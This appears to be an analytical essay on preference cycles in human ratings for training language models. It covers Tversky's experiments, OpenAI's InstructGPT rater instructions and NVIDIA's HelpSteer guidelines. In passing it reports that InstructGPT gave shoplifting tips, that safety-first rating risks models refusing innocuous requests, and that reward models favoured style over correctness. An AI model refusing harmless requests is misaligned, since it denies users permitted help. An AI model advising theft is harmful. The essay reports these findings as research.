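In a preliminary session, each student judged all 45 pairs from a set of ten applicants, in which those with higher intellectual ability always scored lower on the other two attributes. To continue, a student had to choose the applicant with lower intellectual ability in at least six of the nine pairs that were neighbours in the ranking by intellectual ability, and the applicant with higher ability in at least seven of the ten most widely separated pairs. Fifteen students met both conditions. Tversky then estimated how large a gap in intellectual ability each of them tended to ignore, and designed sets of five new applicants in which neighbours differed by less than that estimate and those at opposite ends differed by more.

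About two weeks later, the 15 students compared each of the ten pairs in their new set three times. On average, 30.7% of each student's triples were cyclic. Tversky calculated that transitive preferences with some randomness in the choices would have given 19.9%, and a lexicographic semiorder 30.2%. Fourteen of the 15 students had at least one cyclic triple.

None of the participants had noticed that their choices were cyclic. A few firmly denied that this was possible and asked to see the records. One student first thought he had made a mistake, but called the lexicographic semiorder "a reasonable way to make choices" when Tversky described it to him. A rater could presumably apply a tolerance for small differences in good faith and be just as unaware of the cycles it produced.

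The experiments give little idea of how common these cycles are. Tversky selected people who already showed the pattern and, in the second experiment, designed the options around each person's tolerance. He wrote that he was asking whether, and under what conditions, reliable cycles could occur, rather than whether people's preferences are generally transitive.

### Scoring responses or comparing differences

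Tversky also proved that cycles don't require a sharp cut-off. He distinguished two ways of choosing between options. A person can score each option separately and pick the one with the higher score, which is always transitive because the order of numbers is. Or the person can decide how much the difference on each attribute counts and add up the results. With three or more attributes, the second method is guaranteed to be transitive only when every difference counts in proportion to its size, in which case it gives the same result as a weighted total.

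A rule that plays down small differences without ignoring them can also produce cycles. Suppose a rater squares the gap in safety, so one grade counts as 1 and two grades count as 4. Each grade of helpfulness counts as 0.75. In the example above, A is two grades more helpful than B, which is worth 1.5 and outweighs B's one-grade lead on safety. B beats C for the same reason. But C's two-grade lead over A on safety is worth 4, while A's four-grade lead on helpfulness is worth only 3, so C beats A and completes the cycle.

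The same concern applies to guidelines that let a large gain in helpfulness outweigh a slight loss of safety, as OpenAI's instructions for its 2022 model InstructGPT do in some cases. The layout of the rating form may also matter. Tversky argued that people are more likely to score options separately when they see them one at a time, and to compare differences when they see them attribute by attribute. A form that has raters judge which of two responses is safer, then which is more honest, encourages them to compare differences.

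### Transitive preferences that change from one choice to the next

Tversky's analysis of the gambles treats the option a person chooses most often as the one they prefer. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that this is a mistake, because people may hold different transitive preferences at different times. They imagine an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always prefers to meet her student at the closest of three places, A, B and C. Her rankings on the three days match those of the three people in Condorcet's paradox. Over many weeks, she therefore chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, although her preferences are never cyclic on any one day.

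Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Any single ranking satisfies the condition, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Any mixture of rankings therefore satisfies it too. Someone who meets the condition and chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The academic just meets the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

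Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit somewhere, but according to Regenwetter and colleagues only one did so by a statistically significant amount. The student whose choices appear above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and a over e 15%, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. With 20 judgments per pair, chance could account for an excess of this size. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using Tversky's gambles with updated payoffs and two new sets. Only one student significantly exceeded the limit, in two of the three sets. Regenwetter and colleagues did not reanalyse the choices between college applicants, because three judgments per pair were too few for their method.

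This result matters less to a developer than to a psychologist, because verdicts that a rater gives on different days can form a cycle when combined, even if each comes from a transitive ranking. The dispute does affect the choice of remedy, since removing a tolerance would not help a rater whose priorities keep changing, although a fixed order might.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that the triangle inequality can miss real cycles. Suppose a person's preferences always form a cycle, in one direction 66% of the time and in the other 34%. The sum is then 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which satisfies the inequality even though the person's preferences are never transitive. Birnbaum recommends recording which choices a person makes together in each round, instead of analysing the overall percentages for each pair.

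Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that repeated choices are independent, because students in the replication gave more similar answers in rounds that were close together. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered in *Reply* that the data pass an established test of independence and that Birnbaum's own tests have unknown error rates. But on the main point, Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that there is very little evidence for the kind of cycle Tversky reported.

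Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) tested much larger groups. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, they gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students, and the same gambles with payoffs 100 times as large to another 327. Each student judged every pair twice, with the probabilities shown as numbers. Only five students in the first group and one in the second repeated the predicted cycle among a, c and e. After allowing for random error, Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second had truly cyclic preferences, in either direction.

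In a further experiment, Birnbaum and Gutierrez showed probabilities as pie charts. The estimated share of people with cyclic preferences was about 6% when the charts had no numbers, and between 1% and 2% when they did. They suggest that some people see two similar charts as equal, and then weigh probability against payoff in the usual way. Raters have no exact numbers for safety or honesty, so their comparisons may be more like those with unlabelled charts.

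### Do people follow lexicographic semiorders?

A rater might produce cycles without following a lexicographic semiorder, so Birnbaum devised tests in 2010 that don't depend on finding cycles. Under a lexicographic semiorder, when a difference on the top attribute decides a choice, no change in the lower attributes can reverse it. Suppose someone looks first at the lowest prize, and therefore prefers a 10% chance of $98 and otherwise $20 to an 11% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. That person must also prefer a 10% chance of $22 and otherwise $20 to a 99% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, because the lowest prizes are still $20 and zero.

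Birnbaum's other tests check whether two changes that are each too small to reverse a choice can reverse it together, and whether an attribute on which the options are equal can affect the choice. Neither should happen under a lexicographic semiorder. In four studies, Birnbaum found systematic violations of the first requirement, and most people violated the other two. Few people's choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder, whatever its thresholds and order of attributes. Birnbaum and Gutierrez had already found that most of the people who met Tversky's criterion for cycles were also affected by an attribute on which the options were equal.

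The most favourable recent evidence for Tversky comes from *Violations of transitive preference*, in which Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed his gambling data and four replications. They compared a model with a threshold against one in which people weigh differences, as in the squared example above. One of these models, in a version that predicts cycles, best fitted two-thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions. For about a fifth of all participants, weighing differences explained the choices better than a threshold did. Some people therefore seem to have cyclic preferences, but they may not be ignoring small differences altogether.

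None of these experiments told people to apply a stated tolerance. The disagreement is about how people choose for themselves, usually between gambles. Whichever side is right, a rater who follows the tolerance in the example will always produce a cycle with A, B and C. If few people follow such a rule on their own, as Birnbaum's results suggest, adding one to the guidelines could introduce cycles that raters would not otherwise produce.

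### Exact comparison, a tolerance or fixed grades

Whoever writes a priority order has to decide what counts as a difference in safety. Raters can compare safety exactly, ignore gaps up to a tolerance, or sort responses into fixed grades and treat those in the same grade as equal. To see how these options differ, suppose three responses have safety levels of 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and helpfulness levels of 9, 6 and 3.

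| Rule for safety | A (4.5) and B (5.5) | B (5.5) and C (6.5) | A (4.5) and C (6.5) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | B | C | C | C, B, A |
| Tolerance of one point | A | B | C | Cycle |
| New grades at 2, 4, 6 and 8 | A | C | C | C, A, B |
| New grades at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | B | B | C | B, C, A |

Exact comparison ranks responses consistently but ignores helpfulness, because no two responses are equally safe. A tolerance treats equal gaps the same anywhere on the scale but loses transitivity. Grades restore transitivity by counting only gaps that cross a grade boundary, so equal gaps can be treated differently. If new grades start at 4 and 6, the one-point gap between B and C counts but the one-point gap between A and B doesn't. Moving the boundaries by a point reverses this and puts B first instead of C.

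No choice of tolerance or boundaries avoids this conflict. A rule that ignores every safety gap up to some size and acts on every larger one will produce a cycle on responses like these, where two small gaps add up to a large one and the less safe responses are more helpful. To prevent cycles, a rule that ranks by safety first and helpfulness second has to count some small gaps or ignore some larger ones.

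If raters must judge each pair afresh, a tolerance has one advantage over exact comparison: it stops random error from deciding near-ties. Suppose a rater's error in judging each safety gap has a standard deviation of 1. When three responses are equally safe but clearly differ in helpfulness, exact comparison produces a cycle 25% of the time, and a tolerance of 2 cuts this to about 2%. When the responses are 1.5 points apart on safety and the safer ones are less helpful, exact comparison produces a cycle only about 0.6% of the time, but the tolerance produces one about 42% of the time. A tolerance therefore suits sets of responses that are nearly all equally safe, and works badly when safety varies widely and conflicts with helpfulness.

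Fixed grades avoid cycles in both cases, provided the rater grades each response once and treats even a one-grade difference as decisive. Their drawback is that they treat responses near a boundary arbitrarily. If a guideline writer tries to soften this by telling raters to treat neighbouring grades as equal, the cycles come back, because that rule is a tolerance of one grade.

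## OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions: a priority order with an exception

Guideline writers can also keep a priority order and add an exception for lopsided trade-offs. OpenAI did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses, fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to fine-tune the language model GPT-3.

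OpenAI revised the instructions during the project, and they do not show how its raters work today. They are still worth studying because OpenAI published the wording of the exception and used the opposite order at another stage of the same project.

### The rule and its exception

In the final evaluations, raters judged whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Truthfulness and harmlessness correspond roughly to honesty and safety. Style was not ranked separately, but writing clearly and not rambling counted towards helpfulness.

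For most tasks, raters had to rank a more truthful and harmless response above a more helpful one. But they had to rank the more helpful response higher if it was "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful / harmless", and the task did not seem to be in a "high stakes domain" such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user asks for ideas for a week in Lisbon. One response names three museums and describes them correctly. Another plans every day in full but gives the wrong opening hours for one café. A labeler who always put truthfulness first would prefer the three museums, but under the exception the labeler would prefer the plan.

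When two outputs differ slightly in truthfulness, OpenAI's exception ranks the less truthful one higher only if it is much more helpful. If it is modestly more helpful, the more truthful output ranks higher. The exception is narrower than a tolerance, which would let any gain in helpfulness decide such a pair.

The condition about high stakes cannot cause a cycle if the rater judges the stakes once for each prompt, because the exception is then available for every pair of responses or for none. On a medical question the exception is unavailable, which leaves something close to a strict order.

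OpenAI did not rank truthfulness and harmlessness against each other. If two responses were similarly helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm an end user. If the task did not make this clear, they had to mark a tie. The rule did not cover a pair in which one response was more truthful, the other was more harmless, and one of them was also much more helpful.

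For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. It acknowledged that the trade-offs could be hard and told raters to use their "best judgment". A rater who gives each response a single overall score avoids preference cycles, but one who compares each pair afresh may not.

### A cycle under the exception

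Suppose three responses to an everyday question are equally harmless, and a rater grades them from 1 to 5 on the other two attributes.

| Response | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 |

Let "slightly" mean one grade and "much more" mean two grades or more. B is two grades more helpful than A and only one grade less truthful, so the exception applies and B beats A. C beats B for the same reason. C is four grades more helpful than A but two grades less truthful, which is more than a slight loss, so the exception does not apply and A beats C. The rater's three preferences therefore form a cycle.

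These thresholds are an illustrative reading, because OpenAI did not define either phrase. The cycle arises for the same reason as in Tversky's lexicographic semiorders, because the rule allows each of two small losses but not their sum.

Cycles are rare with these thresholds. If all grades are equally likely and the two attributes are independent, about 0.12% of triples form a cycle, a tenth of the rate for a one-grade tolerance. A cycle requires three responses with consecutive truthfulness grades, whose helpfulness grades fall from 5 to 3 to 1 as truthfulness rises. If "much more" means three grades or more, cycles are impossible on a five-grade scale, because two such gains in a row would need seven grades. But OpenAI's raters did not grade truthfulness and helpfulness on a five-grade scale, so the instructions do not rule out cycles in this way.

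A guideline writer can keep some of the exception without allowing cycles, but has to give up at least one of the three verdicts. Under the weighted rules in the table below, one grade of truthfulness counts as much as 1.5 grades of helpfulness.

| Rule | Ranking | Verdicts it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | C, B, A | A over C |
| Truthfulness of at least 2, then fixed weights | B, A, C | C over B |
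| Strict order, truthfulness first | A, B, C | B over A, and C over B |

Fixed weights let a very large gain in helpfulness make up for a loss of two grades in truthfulness. The pass mark puts C last, even though C is much more helpful than B and only one grade less truthful. The strict order never lets helpfulness outweigh truthfulness. OpenAI's rule avoids each of these results in any single comparison, but its verdicts on the three pairs form a cycle.

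### Why rankings would not reveal the cycle

To collect training data, OpenAI showed raters four to nine responses to a prompt and had them rank the whole set rather than judge separate pairs. On the rating form, raters first gave each response an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about particular faults, such as harmful advice. They then ranked the responses from best to worst, with ties where two seemed similar in quality.

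A single ranking cannot contain a cycle. If B ranks above A and C ranks above B, then C ranks above A, even if the instructions would favor A in a comparison of A and C alone. A rater who ranks all three responses from the example must therefore depart from the rule for at least one pair or declare a tie.

Which pair ends up ranked against the instructions may depend on the order in which the rater makes comparisons. Suppose a rater starts with A and B and puts B first. If the rater next compares C with B, C goes to the top, the ranking is C, B, A, and the rater never compares C with A. If the rater instead compares C with A, C goes to the bottom, the ranking is B, A, C, and the rater never compares C with B. The rater follows the instructions in every comparison either way, but C is first in one ranking and last in the other.

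The other responses on the screen can also change how a rater ranks two responses. A rater who sees only A and C should prefer A. Adding B, which lies between them on both attributes, can lead the same rater to rank C above A.

The reward model then learns from these verdicts as if the rater had given each one separately. Ouyang and colleagues broke every ranking into all the pairs it implied: six for four responses and 36 for nine. For each ranking, training minimised the average over its pairs of

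−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

The loss for a pair is small when the reward model gives the preferred response a much higher score. Averaging the loss over the pairs in each ranking gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four, although the ranking of nine contains six times as many pairs. The training set had about 33,000 prompts, so the rankings implied between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

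The pairs from one ranking are closely related, so the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as if they were independent. After a single pass, it had learned the particular examples too closely and predicted new ones less well. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together.

A ranking of C, B, A gives the reward model three pairs, including C over A. Under the instructions, a rater comparing only A and C should prefer A, but nothing in the data marks this pair as unusual, so the model learns to score C higher even though it is less truthful.

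If raters resolve the conflict differently, the cycle can come back when a developer pools their rankings. Suppose three raters rank the responses C, B, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B. Each ranking departs from the exception rule on just one pair. But this is Condorcet's paradox again, because two of the three raters put B above A, two put C above B, and two put A above C, so the majority preferences form the same cycle that each rater avoided.

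Ranking does have an advantage over separate pairwise comparisons, because it can reveal differences between raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states that identifying the mix of preferences among raters who want different things requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise verdicts. For example, if half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, each response wins half its comparisons with each of the others. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common, so only the full rankings distinguish a divided group from one with no pattern. InstructGPT's reward model learned from pairs, so its training did not use this information.

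Learning from whole rankings does not make cycles easier to represent. Huang and colleagues note that Plackett-Luce, a model of how people rank several options, still relies on a single score for each option. Some models that compare responses directly in pairs can represent cycles, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses.

To find out whether the exception causes cycles, a developer would have to show the same responses to raters in separate pairs. The test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and even three may not be enough, because if B beats both A and C, no verdict on A and C can complete a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, tested AI judges in this way and found violations of transitivity at rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These judges were not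 applying OpenAI's exception, but the result shows that separate comparisons can expose inconsistencies that a single ranking would hide.

### Helpfulness first in training, last in evaluation

When raters ranked responses for the training data, OpenAI told them to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. Truthfulness and harmlessness came first only in the final evaluations.

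The training order ranks the three example responses C, B, A because helpfulness differs in every pair. A strict order with truthfulness first ranks them A, B, C. The reward model therefore learned to give higher scores to responses that the final evaluators might have rated lower.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were exploring ways to sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness first in training, particularly by having the model refuse certain requests. They cautioned that applications carry different levels of risk, so developers would probably want to configure what the model refuses when they use it. They also warned that the model might overgeneralize and refuse innocuous requests, which would be undesirable for most applications.

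The second concern applies to any guideline that puts safety first. If raters prefer refusals because they look safer, the reward model may learn to favour refusals in general. The exception offers some protection, since a useful answer to an everyday question will often be much more helpful than a refusal and at most slightly less harmless. But OpenAI described the exception as part of its final evaluations, so the results do not show whether it would have prevented needless refusals if raters had used it for training.

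InstructGPT tended to answer potentially harmful requests, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to the priority on helpfulness in its training data. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested ways to do it, whereas GPT-3 replied with a list of other questions.

Even so, raters in the final evaluations preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 percentage points). This shows that the model did well despite the change of order, but it is weak evidence about which order works better, because raters judged both models by the same rule and GPT-3 had no training on raters' preferences. A direct test would train two models on the same responses, with raters putting helpfulness first for one and truthfulness and harmlessness first for the other.

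The wording of instructions can affect a model in less obvious ways. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model had learned to favor it. They also called for more research on how instructions affect the data and the resulting model.

Mercor, a company that supplies human raters, uses much the same order as InstructGPT's training stage in its undated template, *Example RLHF guidelines*. It tells annotators to rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness "in that order", and then to explain any trade-offs they made. A strict order would leave no trade-offs to explain, so the request suggests that annotators may weigh the attributes against each other.

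OpenAI used another rule to test for toxic language. Raters saw the opening of a sentence and several continuations, graded each continuation for toxicity and for how plausibly it followed the opening, and then ranked them. If all the continuations were plausible, differences in toxicity took priority, even small ones, so a continuation that was slightly more plausible but also slightly more toxic had to rank lower.

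This rule depends on whether every continuation in the set is plausible, so adding one implausible continuation could change how a rater ranks the others. Judging each continuation separately against a pass mark would avoid this problem. It was also unclear what score counted as plausible. The instructions gave a score of 2 as an example of a plausible continuation, but on their scale from 1 to 7, a score of 4 meant only "somewhat plausible". A stated minimum score would avoid this ambiguity.

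### How far raters agreed

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had screened them, partly on how well their rankings matched those of its researchers. A second group, who were not screened and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered these rates quite high for such a complex task, and compared them with 73% agreement among researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

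Agreement between raters does not measure transitivity, because two raters can agree on every pair and share the same cycle. They can also disagree on many pairs while each gives a consistent ranking. Readers also cannot tell from an overall agreement rate whether raters disagreed about the facts, about what counted as "slightly" less truthful, or about whether a task was high-stakes.

The rate gives a rough idea of how much inconsistency ranking might hide. If the first group had judged pairs separately, the rough calculation used for Boubdir and colleagues' annotators, which counts all disagreement as error, would put cycles in about 14% of triples. Ranking removes such cycles from each rater's data, whether they come from carelessness or from the exception.

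### What OpenAI has published since

Much of what OpenAI has published since 2022 describes how its models should behave, rather than how raters should choose between two responses. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that human reviewers rated possible ChatGPT outputs under written guidelines. Some guidance was specific, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and some was general, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. OpenAI met with reviewers weekly to answer their questions and clarify the guidelines.

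Such meetings could help raters agree on what "slightly" means, but that agreement would not make preferences based on the exception transitive. OpenAI also published part of the guidelines as *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, which covers inappropriate requests and "culture war" topics, among other things.

In May 2024, OpenAI released the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition* that it included guidance on conflicting objectives and instructions. For instance, a developer's instructions took precedence over a user's when the two conflicted.

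OpenAI's later study, *Collective alignment* (2025), did not give participants an order of attributes. About 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preferences. An AI model that ranked the same responses under the Model Spec agreed with them about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautioned that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec, and noted that participants had judged differences in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how people would settle conflicts between principles.

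In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used data from the same participants to study the reasons behind their preferences. Participants rated criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10, according to how much they wanted a response to avoid or meet them, and could add their own. In the fuller of two versions, a response's score depends on the average ratings of the criteria it meets, with more weight for criteria that more people rated. The weights are fixed for each prompt, so ranking responses by their total scores cannot produce a cycle, even though some criteria conflict.

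In a follow-up study with 982 people, Hitzig and colleagues broke rankings of three responses into pairs, and the higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of the time. People's choices were nearly even when the two scores were close, and they chose the higher-scoring response more consistently when the scores were far apart. A weighted total can therefore treat near-ties as uncertain without a rule about which differences are slight.

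By 2026, OpenAI's main published priority order ranked sources of instructions instead of attributes of responses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "Chain of Command", which settles conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by the authority of each source. Some safety rules are fixed, so developers and users cannot override them. Only an explicit instruction can override the default of truthfulness, but the model can adapt its tone and style to the context without one.

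Truthfulness is therefore harder to set aside than style, but a slightly more truthful response need not always beat one that is much better written. OpenAI gives its models lists of considerations to balance in grey areas because it does not think a single mechanical rule can settle every case. Raters who used such lists to compare responses would be weighing considerations against each other, and they would avoid cycles only if they gave each consideration the same weight in every pair.

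## NVIDIA's HelpSteer guidelines: a four-level order and its revision

The chipmaker NVIDIA also trains language models and publishes preference data from human annotators, along with the guidelines they followed. Its 2024 guidelines come closer to a strict priority order than OpenAI's did, because they contain no exception for lopsided trade-offs. In 2025 NVIDIA switched to an order that starts with an overall judgment of how helpful each response is.

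*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA collected the earlier data. NVIDIA took prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, generated two responses to each with language models, and hired annotators through the data company Scale AI. The annotators graded each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose between the two responses and explained their choice in writing.

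### The order from 2024

For the choice between responses, the guidelines list four attributes in order of priority and add that "trade-offs should favor higher priority characteristics".

| Priority | Attribute | What annotators look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction following | The response does everything the prompt asks, including what the prompt only implies |
| 2 | Correctness | The facts are right and complete, and the response challenges false premises and admits uncertainty |
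| 3 | Formatting | The layout suits the content |
| 4 | Clarity | The response is well written, easy to understand and free of irrelevant detail |

The same flaw can belong to different levels on different prompts. If the user asked for a table, leaving it out breaks an instruction, which belongs to the top level. Otherwise, a missing table is only a formatting flaw. The order can vary like this between prompts without creating preference cycles.

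Annotators can still have to weigh requirements against each other within the top level. The guidelines give the example of a request for a five-day itinerary in Portugal focused on surfing. Annotators have to check the length, the country and the amount of surfing, and give more weight to the core instructions. Weighing causes no cycles if the weights stay the same for every pair, but picking whichever response meets more of the requests would bring back the majority rule within the top attribute.

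### A forced choice with a tie-break

Annotators could mark either response as slightly better, better or much better. They could also reject both if the responses were so bad that choosing between them didn't matter. They could not call two responses equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to make a choice and look harder at small differences.

Lambert's slider also forced a choice, but NVIDIA's guidelines add a tie-break. Under them, annotators prefer the shorter response if everything else is tied, and use their own judgment only if the lengths are the same too. Length therefore acts as a fifth attribute at the bottom of the order, so three responses that tie on everything else get a consistent ranking from shortest to longest.

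Cycles like those in Tversky's experiments remain possible if annotators overlook small differences in clarity. They may prefer response A to B and B to C because the preferred response is shorter and only slightly less clear, but prefer C to A because the difference in clarity is now large enough to notice.

Not all annotators accepted the forced choice. About 7.6% of the written justifications didn't state which response was better, and some of these claimed that the two were equal.

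### When a difference counts as slight

The guidelines also explain which differences justify each strength of preference. Their main conditions are as follows.

| Verdict | Instruction following and correctness | Formatting and clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | No difference | A minor difference, or none |
| Better | The winner has flaws, but the loser ignores the instructions or is wrong | One response is clearer or better formatted |
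| Much better | One response is correct, or follows all the instructions, and the other doesn't | A major difference in readability and formatting |

Small differences in style therefore produce weak verdicts, and large ones can produce strong verdicts. Differences in instruction following or correctness, however small, never produce a weak verdict.

Suppose two responses describe the history of a bridge equally well, except that one gets the opening year wrong by a year. The error is trivial, but because it concerns correctness, the annotator can't choose "slightly better" and must choose at least "better". A near-tie on correctness thus gets a stronger label than a small but obvious difference in layout.

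An annotator who finds this too harsh could ignore the wrong year, treat the responses as equally correct and choose between them on formatting. The annotator could then rate one "slightly better", but would also be applying an unwritten tolerance for small differences in correctness, which can produce cycles.

The published examples don't make clear how annotators should treat small differences. In a pair about photosynthesis, the winning response has a better style and gives additional facts, and it is rated "slightly better". In a pair about renewable energy, the winning response gives additional information about the effects of switching to renewables, and it is rated "better". The guidelines treat completeness as part of correctness, so if the additional facts made the photosynthesis response more complete, it should have been rated at least "better" too.

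In the example of a "much better" response, the prompt asks for four actions that can increase the emission of oxygen, listed with lower-case letters starting from D. The winner labels its items d to g. The loser labels them D to G, and it also recommends exercise and a higher rate of respiration, both of which use up oxygen. The justification mentions these factual errors as well as the capital letters. A rater who weighed all the attributes together, instead of following a strict order, would also choose the winner, so the example doesn't show how much the capital letters matter by themselves.

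A harder test would put the factual errors in the list with lower-case letters. An annotator who applied the order literally would then prefer the inaccurate list, because the prompt asked for lower-case letters and instructions come before correctness. Another annotator could avoid this result by arguing that the core instruction was to list actions that really increase oxygen. The preference would therefore depend on whether the annotator counted the scientific errors as failures of instruction following or of correctness.

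### How far annotators agreed

NVIDIA asked for three to five independent annotations of each pair and recorded each one as a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

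| Stage | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All annotations | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three most similar annotations and dropping pairs on which these still differed widely | 0.843 |
| After also dropping pairs with an average of zero | 0.878 |

NVIDIA first removed the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar annotations were more than two points apart. It then averaged those three annotations for each remaining pair and rounded the result to a whole number. The result was zero for 22% of these pairs, which NVIDIA dropped, leaving 7,118.

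Much of the rise in agreement comes from the filtering itself. If three annotators chose among the six verdicts at random, 28% of pairs would pass the first filter, and agreement on those pairs would be about 0.8. NVIDIA's annotators did better than chance, since 90% of their pairs passed. But the pass rate also depends on the number of annotators. With five annotators, every pair passes, because at least three must favour the same response and verdicts for the same response are at most two points apart.

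This can turn a near-tie into a clear preference. Suppose five annotators split three to two over a tiny difference in correctness, and each rates their preferred response "better" because the guidelines rule out "slightly better". The three most similar annotations are the identical ones from the majority, so the pair enters the training data as a unanimous "better", without the two dissenting annotations.

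The pairs with an average of zero are a different kind of near-tie. After the first filter, an average can round to zero only if all three annotators chose "slightly better" but disagreed about the winner. If they followed the guidelines, they saw no difference in instruction following or correctness. NVIDIA did not let annotators record ties, but it identified many by averaging the verdicts and excluded those pairs from training.

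The order of the responses may also have influenced close choices. The second response won in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of this gap came from verdicts of "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured the response they read last.

Some of the disagreement was about taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed individual annotations from HelpSteer2, the dataset of grades that accompanies the preference labels. They inferred preferences from the helpfulness grades and found that annotators diverged on 24% of pairs. In a sample they examined by hand, verbosity played a part in 44% of the disagreements, formatting in 32%, and errors, including made-up facts, in 24%. Some disagreements had several causes.

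A priority order puts correctness before formatting, but it doesn't determine whether headings improve a short answer. Annotators who follow the order can therefore still disagree about its lower levels.

### Multiplying the training loss by strength

The strength labels matter because Wang and colleagues used them to train a reward model. Their Scaled Bradley-Terry loss is the standard loss for a pair, multiplied by the strength m of the preference:

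−m log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

The strength m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Multiplying the loss by m has much the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. An older variant instead subtracts m from the difference between the scores inside σ, which pushes the model to keep the scores of a "much better" pair further apart. If the model already scores the right response one point higher and m is 3, the older variant gives a loss of 2.13 and the scaled loss gives 0.94. The scaled loss therefore pushes the model less to change a prediction that is already correct.

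NVIDIA compared the losses using RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 tasks on which a reward model must score a better response above a worse one. NVIDIA trained some models from a general language model and others from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness grades.

| Loss | From a general language model | From a model of helpfulness grades |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5% | 92.7% |
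| With the strength subtracted | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled by strength | 92.7% | 93.7% |

With a further adjustment, the best model reached 94.1% and ranked first among more than 140 reward models on October 1, 2024.

That ranking is now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, top models scored above 95% on RewardBench. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) considered it no longer relevant for comparing them and used RM-Bench, which includes hard cases where the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. The model that had scored 94.1% on RewardBench chose correctly in only 48.0% of these cases, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 92.2% when length and formatting favoured the right response.

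The model's scores often favored style over correctness, although the guidelines for its training data put correctness first. In the chat part of RM-Bench, a wrong response can differ from the right one by a single word, so a reward model may miss the error and respond only to the style. The priority order is unlikely to be the only factor, because a newer language model trained on the same preference data scored 64.5% on the hard cases.

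Wang and colleagues expected the scaled loss to be more robust to annotators' mistakes, because mistakes are more common when one response is only slightly better and the loss gives those pairs the least weight. This argument doesn't hold for near-ties on instruction following or correctness, which annotators can easily misjudge but have to mark as "better" or "much better". Each of these mistakes counts at least twice as much as one about a small difference in style.

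The scaled loss could, however, help resolve some cycles. Suppose annotators overlook small errors and, because of formatting, find A slightly better than B and B slightly better than C. But they find C much better than A because it is far more accurate. The standard loss would give all three responses the same score. The scaled loss counts the preference for C over A three times, so the best-fitting scores put C about 1.3 points above A, with B halfway between them. The model then predicts that C beats A 78% of the time, and it reverses both slight preferences. The scaled loss thus favors the higher-priority attribute, as long as the preferences based on that attribute carry the stronger labels.

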